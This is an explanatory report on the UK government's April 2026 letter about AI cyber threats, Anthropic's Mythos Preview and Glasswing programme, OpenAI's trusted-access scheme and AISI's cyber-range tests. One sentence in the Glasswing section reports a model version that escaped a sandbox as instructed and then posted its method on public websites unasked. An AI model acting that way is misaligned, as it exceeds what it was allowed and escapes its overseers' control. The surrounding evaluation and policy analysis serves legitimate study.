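# The UK government's open letter of April 2026 on AI cyber threats to businesses

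## The letter of 15 April 2026 and its background

On 15 April 2026 two British ministers published an open letter warning business leaders that new artificial intelligence (AI) models were changing the cyber threat to their firms, meaning the danger that someone breaks into their computer systems to steal, spy, extort or disrupt. The signatories were Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, who works across the Home Office (the interior ministry) and the Cabinet Office (the department at the centre of government). They addressed the letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), to firms of any size rather than a fixed list of companies, and asked "every business leader reading this" to act.

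The ministers wrote the letter in response to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had announced eight days earlier. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The ministers called it "Mythos" and treated it as the latest case of a wider trend among frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

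### Institutions and terms

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Kendall's ministry, is one of three public bodies that recur in the letter and in what followed. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that Andy Burnham removed Kendall on 20 July 2026, the day he became prime minister, and merged the department into the business ministry.

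The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for their capabilities and risks. It has measured their hacking ability since 2023, and it had early access to Mythos Preview. AISI was part of DSIT when the ministers wrote the letter. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that it moved to the Cabinet Office in the July reorganisation.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It advises organisations on cyber defence, helps to handle serious attacks and publishes assessments of what attackers are likely to do next. The ministers took the letter's advice from the NCSC, which monitors attackers and victims, and its figures from AISI, which tests models in a laboratory.

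A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program or its settings that an attacker can take advantage of, and an *exploit* is a tool for doing so. A *patch* is an update that fixes the mistake, but it protects only the firms that install it. Firms that don't may be worse off than before, because the patch's release also tells attackers that the vulnerability exists. Someone who can find vulnerabilities quickly can help software makers or attackers, which is why people on both sides of the security business took such an interest in Mythos.

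### What the ministers wrote

The letter runs to fewer than a thousand words. Kendall and Jarvis began by writing that the worst attacks had for years depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was "now shifting". They wrote that new AI models were "becoming capable" of finding weaknesses in software and writing the code to exploit them, which "previously required rare expertise", at a speed and scale that would have been impossible a year before. The ministers cited no attack in which a criminal had used such a model, and they wrote about criminals' use of the models in the future tense.

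The ministers' evidence begins with Mythos, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found to be "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published two days before the letter, supports the comparison. It reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. But AISI also warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders, and that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The ministers left out this warning, which is probably the most useful sentence in AISI's account for a firm judging its own exposure, because it suggests that the demonstrated danger falls first on those with poor defences.

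The ministers wrote that AISI assessed frontier model capabilities to be doubling every four months, "compared to every 8 months previously". This became the letter's most widely repeated figure. The ministers did not explain what was doubling. AISI's estimate concerns the length of cyber task that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled human would take, but a reader could easily take it to mean the number of attacks or the harm a model might do. They also did not date the older figure. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* dates AISI's eight-month estimate to November 2025 and a revised estimate of 4.7 months to February 2026, so the older figure was less than six months old when the letter was published.

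The last piece of evidence came on 14 April, the day before the letter, when OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced that it was expanding a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme relaxes some restrictions in its models for people who can prove that they work in cyber defence. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised access for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests.

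Kendall and Jarvis took this as a sign that the effect of AI on cyber security was "not isolated to a single company". The inference is reasonable, though the announcement is a different kind of evidence from AISI's tests. It described who would get access to OpenAI's models and included no measurements that could be compared with the Mythos results. It did show that a second leading developer already rated its current model as highly capable in this field and was preparing for stronger ones.

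The ministers concluded from these items that it was vital to be prepared for the capabilities of frontier models "to rapidly increase over the next year".

They then described what the government was doing. They said AISI gave the state its own verified assessment of the models, and the NCSC published guidance that any business could use. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, would strengthen protections for critical services such as hospitals and energy, and a National Cyber Action Plan would follow "shortly". A week later, Jarvis promised the plan for the summer, but on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still describing it as on its way, as Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026) reported. The bill had not become law by then either. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister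 warns* reported that ministers were considering that month how to strengthen parts of it.

The rest of the letter was for firms. Government action alone would not be enough, the ministers wrote, because criminals would go after ordinary companies "of every size, in every sector" and would choose those with the weakest defences. They made three requests:

1. Boards should take charge of cyber security themselves. A board that had not recently discussed cyber risk should do so at its next meeting, and regularly after that. The ministers pointed directors to the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice and smaller firms to an NCSC toolkit, and asked firms to plan and rehearse their response to a serious incident.
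2. Firms should obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate showing that an organisation has a basic set of security controls, and look to build its requirements into their supply chains.
3. Firms should follow NCSC advice and join its Early Warning service, which is free and can alert an organisation to a possible attack on it.

The ministers acknowledged that none of these steps is specific to AI, describing them as "the same cyber hygiene measures" that officials recommended against traditional threats. They reasoned that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses, such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. If AI lets more attackers search more firms for those weaknesses, removing them becomes more valuable, and no new remedy is needed. This reasoning works less well for a previously unknown vulnerability, because even a firm that installs every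 update on the day it arrives is exposed until a patch exists. The ministers had said that the new models could find software weaknesses, but they did not discuss this case. Their most relevant request was that firms rehearse for an incident they have failed to prevent.

### The sequence in April

The letter came in the middle of a crowded fortnight:

- **7 April.** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.
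- **13 April.** AISI published its test results. By the next day they were circulating among programmers, and Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, was passing on an argument about what they implied for the cost of securing software.
- **14 April.** OpenAI announced the expansion of Trusted Access for Cyber.
- **15 April.** Kendall and Jarvis published their letter. At about the same time Richard Horne, the chief executive of the NCSC, made a similar case to businesses in a letter to the *Financial Times*.
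- **21 to 23 April.** The government held CYBERUK, its annual cyber security conference, in Glasgow. Horne and Jarvis both spoke there on 22 April.

Ministers published the open letter to all British businesses eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, when AISI's findings had been public for only two days. In the days before the letter, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had warned of risks to the whole financial system, while the security technologist Bruce Schneier had cautioned that early claims about Mythos might overstate the immediate threat. The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* reports both statements.

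techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) correctly describes Horne's letter and the ministers' letter as separate documents that coincided. Horne also published his argument on the NCSC's website, in a piece The Record called a companion to the open letter. He wrote more than the ministers did about the benefits for defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

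### The letter and the reports of it

Much of what people remember about the letter is not in it. The differences arose as people retold its contents, not through later edits. The file that the government issued on 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), matches the web version of 22 April apart from small details such as the form of Jarvis's job title.

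The most striking addition is a deadline reported by the Arabic-language news site El Balad, which said Kendall had warned that companies might have only a few months to prepare for a possible wave of sophisticated AI attacks. The letter contains no such warning. Its nearest thing to a deadline is the board's next meeting, and the only period the ministers named for progress in AI is "the next year", which is a period to plan for rather than a date by which attacks will arrive. El Balad was relaying an article in the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, so the "few months" apparently began there. It is unclear whether the *Telegraph* got it from a conversation with Kendall or inferred it from the four-month doubling. It may also have come from OpenAI's announcement, which referred to more capable models "over the next few months", though OpenAI was describing its own release plans.

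In June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* quotes them as writing, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The April letter, published two months earlier, did not take that position.

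A second change concerns skill. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* said that new models could find vulnerabilities and produce exploit code "without human expertise". In IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026), Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, said that "virtually anyone" with an advanced model could now carry out attacks that once needed specialists. The ministers had made a weaker claim, since work that no longer requires *rare* expertise can still require ordinary expertise. Someone may still have to choose the target, get a first foothold in the network and make money from the break-in. Patel's claim may prove right as a forecast, but it is not a government finding. Eastern Eye also had ministers warning that AI was making attacks "cheaper", a word they did not use. Horne did write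 about cost, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, and Eastern Eye may have confused the two documents.

Kendall and Jarvis wrote that Anthropic had "announced" Mythos but did not mention that the company was withholding it from the public. A business leader who read only the letter might well have assumed that criminals could already sign up for the model. The restriction was a major part of the news on 7 April, and Vickers put it near the top of the story in *Mythos And AI Hacking*. El Balad, despite its trouble with the deadline, described the position in April more exactly than the letter did. It reported the restriction and quoted an expert at the security company Sophos who thought that malicious groups had nothing at the level of Mythos yet, and that it was wise to prepare for the day when they might.

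Some coverage also made more basic errors about the letter's authorship. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* followed the text closely but credited the letter to Kendall alone and called her business secretary, a post held by a colleague. IT Security Guru named the NCSC as a joint author, perhaps because Horne's letter appeared at the same time.

In the letter, Jarvis wrote of models "becoming capable". A week later, in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) said that AI was already automating attacks and finding flaws in critical systems "faster than any human team can patch them". The speech is a fair guide to how the security minister saw the matter, but its wording is stronger than the letter's.

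### The appeal of October 2025

The ministers had written to companies about cyber security only six months earlier, after a year in which attacks hit the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The Independent's *UK's leading bosses urged to act on protecting against cyber attacks* reports that the NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the twelve months to the end of August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The NCSC uses that term for incidents in its upper categories of severity.

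Kendall and Jarvis signed the earlier letter, dated 13 October 2025, with four others: the chancellor, Rachel Reeves; the business secretary, Peter Kyle; Horne for the NCSC; and Graeme Biggar, head of the National Crime Agency. According to the UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security to leading UK companies* (2025), they wrote to the chief executives and chairs of every company in the FTSE 100 and FTSE 250, the indexes of the largest firms on the London stock market, and to some other leading companies. A separate open letter went to small businesses and their trade bodies.

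The UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security* (2025) does not mention AI, but its three requests are close to those in the April 2026 letter: make cyber risk a priority for the board, sign up to Early Warning, and require Cyber Essentials in the supply chain. The April letter's plea not to leave the subject to the IT team also had a precedent. In a speech the same week as the 2025 letter, Jarvis complained that cyber security had for too long been "the concern of middle management", a line that Leiu highlighted in *Security Minister urges UK businesses to strengthen cyber resilience*.

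The April letter differed from the October one mainly in its reason for writing and its audience. In October the ministers cited past attacks and the damage they had done. In April they cited laboratory tests of a model that the public could not use, and asked firms to act on where the technology was going. ICAEW, the accountancy body, also saw Mythos as the reason the government had addressed businesses directly about the danger. The October letter was for the leaders of the nation's largest businesses, while the April one was for all businesses, and the request about Cyber Essentials changed accordingly. The ministers had first asked large companies mainly to require the certificate from their suppliers, but in April they told firms in general to get certified themselves.

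The case for the certificate also became broader and vaguer. In October the signatories wrote that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. In April Kendall and Jarvis wrote that holders were "significantly less likely to suffer a damaging cyber incident", but gave no number. Many firms suffer damaging incidents without being able to make an insurance claim, so the two statements are not equivalent.

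The October signatories had also asked each recipient to confirm receipt and name a senior contact for officials. This was hardly practical in an open letter to all British businesses. Kendall and Jarvis requested no reply, so the letter itself gave them no way to learn who had acted on it. Patel, whose account of the threat went beyond theirs, said bluntly that ministers were repeating themselves because too many businesses had still not done what the government had already asked.

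## What Anthropic reported about Mythos and why it withheld the model

The ministers took their statement about Mythos from AISI, but Anthropic's own publications had already made the model famous. On 7 April 2026 the company released an announcement, a technical post by its security researchers and a system card, the long document on abilities and risks that AI developers publish with a new model. In all three, Anthropic was describing its own product, using tests and examples it had chosen. Outsiders have since checked some of the claims, with mixed results.

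### What the model found

Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had within a few weeks found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave three examples, all already patched. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. The third was a set of flaws in Linux that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a computer.

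The technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) was more measured about the FFmpeg flaw, which it did not rate as critical and said would probably be hard to turn into a working attack. For each search, the researchers gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked it to find a vulnerability and left it to work alone. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings besides the old flaw.

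Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attributed its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, other developers who make the same improvements should expect similar results, whether or not they want them. This supports the ministers' statement that "we expect more to follow" better than anything they cited in the letter.

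Anthropic reported in the post that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. According to the system card, the test consisted of 50 sets of crashes with five attempts at each, and Mythos succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72%.

The result of 181 against 2 shows a large improvement, but the test was too narrow for those numbers to be read as a ratio of danger. The testers gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so Mythos did not have to discover anything. They used only one component of Firefox, without the sandbox (the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer) or the browser's other layers of protection. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already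 patched the flaws tested in its next version. Mythos still did better when Anthropic reran the test without those two. In total, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. The gap is also smaller if partial control of the program counts as success. By that measure, hugobowne's *Overview* of the card gives 84% for Mythos and 15.2% for Opus 4.6.

In a second internal test, Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read) and grades the worst failure they can cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets. The improvement was more modest on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests models on reproducing known vulnerabilities, where the score rose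 from 0.67 to 0.83.

The system card also says that Mythos could not find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox when outside testers evaluated it.

### How the findings were checked

Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities was an extrapolation from 198 reports that human security contractors had reviewed by 7 April. Anthropic used a second copy of the model to screen out minor findings, then sent the most serious ones to the contractors before reporting them to the software's maintainers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the cases they reviewed and came within one level in 98%.

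Readers could check very little of what Anthropic reported. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic would not describe the rest for fear of helping attackers. This is normal security practice and hard to fault. As a partial substitute, the company published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of its unpublished reports so that anyone could later confirm that the reports existed in April. The hashes cannot show whether the flaws described in the reports were real or serious.

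Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, and the other 37.6% were either less serious or not flaws at all. The April sample had given more favourable results, though the two sets of figures measure slightly different things.

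Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found a wider gap when Project Glasswing was nearly five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for the published findings that both Claude and the software's maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may grade flaws in their own software leniently, and the published findings are a small, unrepresentative part of the whole, so the true figure could lie somewhere in between. Garrity also found that Anthropic's public records were inconsistent, with 421 patched flaws on its dashboard and 202 in its detailed ledger.

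Patches are better evidence than severity ratings, because a software maker with no stake in Anthropic's reputation has to decide that a flaw is worth fixing. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Progress in open-source software has been much slower. The table combines the May update with the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November. It also uses a mailing-list message, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which recorded the totals for May.

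| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Anthropic attributed the low figure partly to a shortage of people to check reports and write fixes, and wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Some maintainers may also have thought the reports did not deserve much attention. About 3,200 of the 5,087 reports went out without any check by an outside firm.

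By November the firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will not fix. The November totals show that AI can find many real flaws, but they cover every Claude model that Anthropic used, so they do not show how many of those flaws Mythos found.

### Project Glasswing

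Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, and what they saw persuaded the company not to sell it to the public. It wanted defenders to have the model first. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, since defenders can fix flaws before releasing their code, but they feared a rough period before then. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks had concerned them most, more than its ability to find them.

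No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model, and the company could reverse the decision at any time. Anthropic stated in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy that sets out how it assesses catastrophic risks.

Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, its alternative to a public release. The project had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence, by searching their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After the free usage, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small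 pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

Anthropic used automated monitors to detect signs of misuse by its partners, such as the development of computer worms. It did not block the requests that triggered them, because legitimate defenders often need to do things that look like attacks. For safety, it relied mainly on choosing trustworthy partners. It also urged them not to use Mythos where a reckless action could do lasting harm. In one test, an early version that had been told to break out of a sandbox did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

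None of the launch partners was British. Most of the firms Kendall and Jarvis were addressing could expect to benefit from Glasswing only indirectly, by installing a partner's patch for a product they used.

Some independent observers thought the restriction was right, including the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

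### The sceptics and Epoch AI's review

Others suspected a sales campaign. A reputation for having built something too dangerous to release helps a company compete for customers and investors. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who did not doubt some of the results but complained that outsiders could not test the model and that the human role in the discoveries was unclear.

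Bruce Schneier was harsher after the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was simply untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. He also found it suspicious that the data showed so many flaws and so few patches.

The best evidence for Schneier's view comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos produced five findings there. According to Garrity, one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. The vulnerability was of low severity, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos did better than the AI tools the project had used before. But curl is among the most heavily examined programs in the world, and those earlier tools had already been used to check it. Less examined software probably has more flaws left to find.

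Some defenders of the alarm did not endorse all of Anthropic's claims. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who had made an early explainer video about the model, put the odds that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was roughly what one would expect from a larger model and the passage of time. He still supported Glasswing because he thought the model's abilities had crossed a dangerous threshold, even without a break in the trend.

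In June, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published the most thorough attempt to settle the matter. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into a single index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests too easy to show a difference. By this estimate, a model like Mythos would have appeared by about November 2026 if the earlier trend had continued. Anthropic reached that level sooner, but the preparation the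 ministers asked for would have been sensible either way.

Epoch AI's index is not fully independent of Anthropic. Much of the jump came from four tests. Anthropic built one and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The fourth was AISI's set of simulated attacks. AISI separately found a "step up", which is the main reason to think the result does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

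Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. It looked at 21 organisations and found that the serious vulnerabilities they published exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The rise may reflect the large sums Glasswing brought for bug-hunting as well as Mythos itself, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as much. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. This doesn't show that those models could have replaced Mythos, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program with no hint of where to look.

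Epoch AI concluded that the advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Garrity's later comparison with the maintainers' ratings casts some doubt on the claim about judgement. The conclusion about exploitation is better supported and matters more to ordinary firms. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos could also build exploits for flaws that were already public, work that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Firms therefore have less time to install patches than they used to, whether or not AI finds more new flaws.

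### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Kendall and Jarvis could have put more emphasis on OpenAI's programme as evidence that the change went beyond one company. OpenAI had started it two months before they wrote, and before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had used Mythos.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February together with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cyber security risk under its safety framework. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate an attack and was acting as a precaution. It released the model widely but trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitoring to detect suspicious use. These safeguards also hinder legitimate security work, since a request to find weaknesses in code might come from its owner or from an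 attacker. OpenAI's solution, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), is to give verified users fewer refusals while still prohibiting them from stealing data, spreading malicious software and testing systems without permission.

OpenAI checked individuals' identity using a photograph of a government document. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could help defenders examine software without its source code. This helps them work out whether a suspicious program is malicious. OpenAI at first limited the model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and warned that it might restrict use where it could not see what customers were doing.

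Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public and chose a small group of defenders to use it. OpenAI thought it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred to let people qualify for access through clear criteria. It believed existing safeguards were good enough for wide release of its current models. That was easier to say about GPT-5.4 than it would have been about a model with Mythos's record, so the companies disagreed partly on principle and partly because they had different models to release.

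OpenAI later added GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller set of closely vetted defenders and, from 1 June, required approved users to have phishing-resistant logins, as reported in Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

### What became of the restriction

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had better safeguards. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Anthropic widened Glasswing to about 200 partners in early June.

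On 9 June, eighteen days after the statement about safeguards, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with a filter. The filter passes high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to a summary of the company's announcements on the unofficial site mythos.one. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 at the same time, with some of those safeguards lifted for trusted partners. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests.

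Within two months of the letter, anyone could use a model of the class that Anthropic had called too risky to release in April, though not for everything it could do. Glasswing had restricted who could use the model, whereas Fable 5 relies on a filter to recognise dangerous requests, including disguised ones. The filter matters more now because the models behind it have improved. Anthropic reported in a later system card that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

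On 6 October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's closed list with an approach closer to OpenAI's. Security professionals can apply to an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers and gives those who qualify advanced cyber capabilities and fewer blocked requests. All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and will include new models as they are released. The original Glasswing members move to a tier called Specialized Access.

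## The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos

Almost everything known about Mythos in the second week of April came from the company that built it. The main exception was testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had run its own exercises on many models from different developers, so it could compare Mythos with them on equal terms.

AISI tested Mythos on capture-the-flag tasks, which test single skills, and on cyber ranges, which test whether a model can combine those skills into a long attack. Mythos stood out more on the cyber ranges, and much of the later disagreement about how big an advance it was comes from people looking at only one kind of test.

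### Single skills

In a capture-the-flag task, the testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed system. The model has to find the flaw and use it to reach the flag. The result is clear because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. AISI can also set the same task for every new model.

By July 2026 the suite had 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The easiest tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks call for roughly one to three years' experience in the field, practitioner tasks for three to ten, and expert tasks for more than ten. Only 8 of the 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time are expert tasks.

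AISI averaged Mythos's results over five attempts per task. It capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

Other developers' models had improved too. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* described Mythos's April scores on single tasks as broadly comparable with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, within about three weeks of the ministers' letter. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the expert-level scores from that round: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos was about level with GPT-5.5 but 16 points ahead of GPT-5.4, a larger lead than "broadly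 comparable" suggests.

The four percentages are also too imprecise to justify their decimal places. All four are consistent with a total of 105 attempts, which would be 21 tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 had three more successes than Mythos. Attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, so the comparison depends on how the models did on about twenty tasks.

Some of the tasks are now too easy to measure further progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, Mythos was solving all six of the tasks that AISI estimates would take a human expert eight hours or more. It solved them on every attempt, even under the 2.5-million-token cap. This matters for the ministers' doubling figure, which AISI derived from the same suite.

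### Long attacks

Besides solving puzzles, an intruder breaking into a company has to decide what to do next dozens of times, remember what earlier steps found, and recover when something fails. A cyber range is a simulated network built to test these abilities.

AISI had two ranges in April. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a model that gets stuck halfway still earns a score. The model works through fairly simple software that lets it reason, issue commands and read the results,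 using ordinary security-testing tools. The software condenses the record of the model's work when it grows too long.

The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs a plant or factory. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Mythos, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Several older models had only five attempts at that limit, and AISI stopped the oldest at 10 million tokens. The comparison is therefore most reliable among the three newest models.

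In April AISI reported that Mythos had completed The Last Ones, which no model had done before, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office-computing part of the network.

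AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. In May it reported that this version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten, up from two of ten in AISI's first report on it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners also had the newer checkpoint. The result that ministers relied on in April therefore soon understated the capability of the model some organisations were using, even though Anthropic had not announced a new one.

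By July, completing The Last Ones no longer did much to distinguish a model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer Moonshot planned to make freely downloadable later that month, completed it once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average.

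### What ten attempts can show

Statisticians usually treat three successes in ten attempts as compatible with any true success rate between 7% and 65%, the 95% confidence interval. A model with a true rate of 7% would have about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and a model with a true rate of 65% would have about the same chance of succeeding three or fewer times. The table shows the intervals for the other counts, calculated the same way.

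| Model on The Last Ones | Reported in 2026 | Completed | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 0% to 45% |

The ranges overlap a great deal. If Mythos and Opus 4.6 had been equally good in April, and three of their twenty attempts were bound to succeed, all three successes would have been Mythos's about one time in ten by luck alone. That is suggestive, but most researchers would want more evidence before concluding that the models differed. The apparent doubling from three to six completions between the two versions of Mythos is weaker evidence still, since two equally able models would produce a split at least that favourable to the newer one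 nearly one time in five. The evidence is firm only for a difference between the newer Mythos and Opus 4.6, because six completions against none would happen by luck about once in two hundred times.

The average number of steps completed is also evidence, because it includes every attempt, even the failures. Mythos's lead of six steps over the next best model is hard to dismiss. But the average is an imperfect measure of skill because the steps are not equally hard, and a model that gets past one difficult step may then complete several easy ones.

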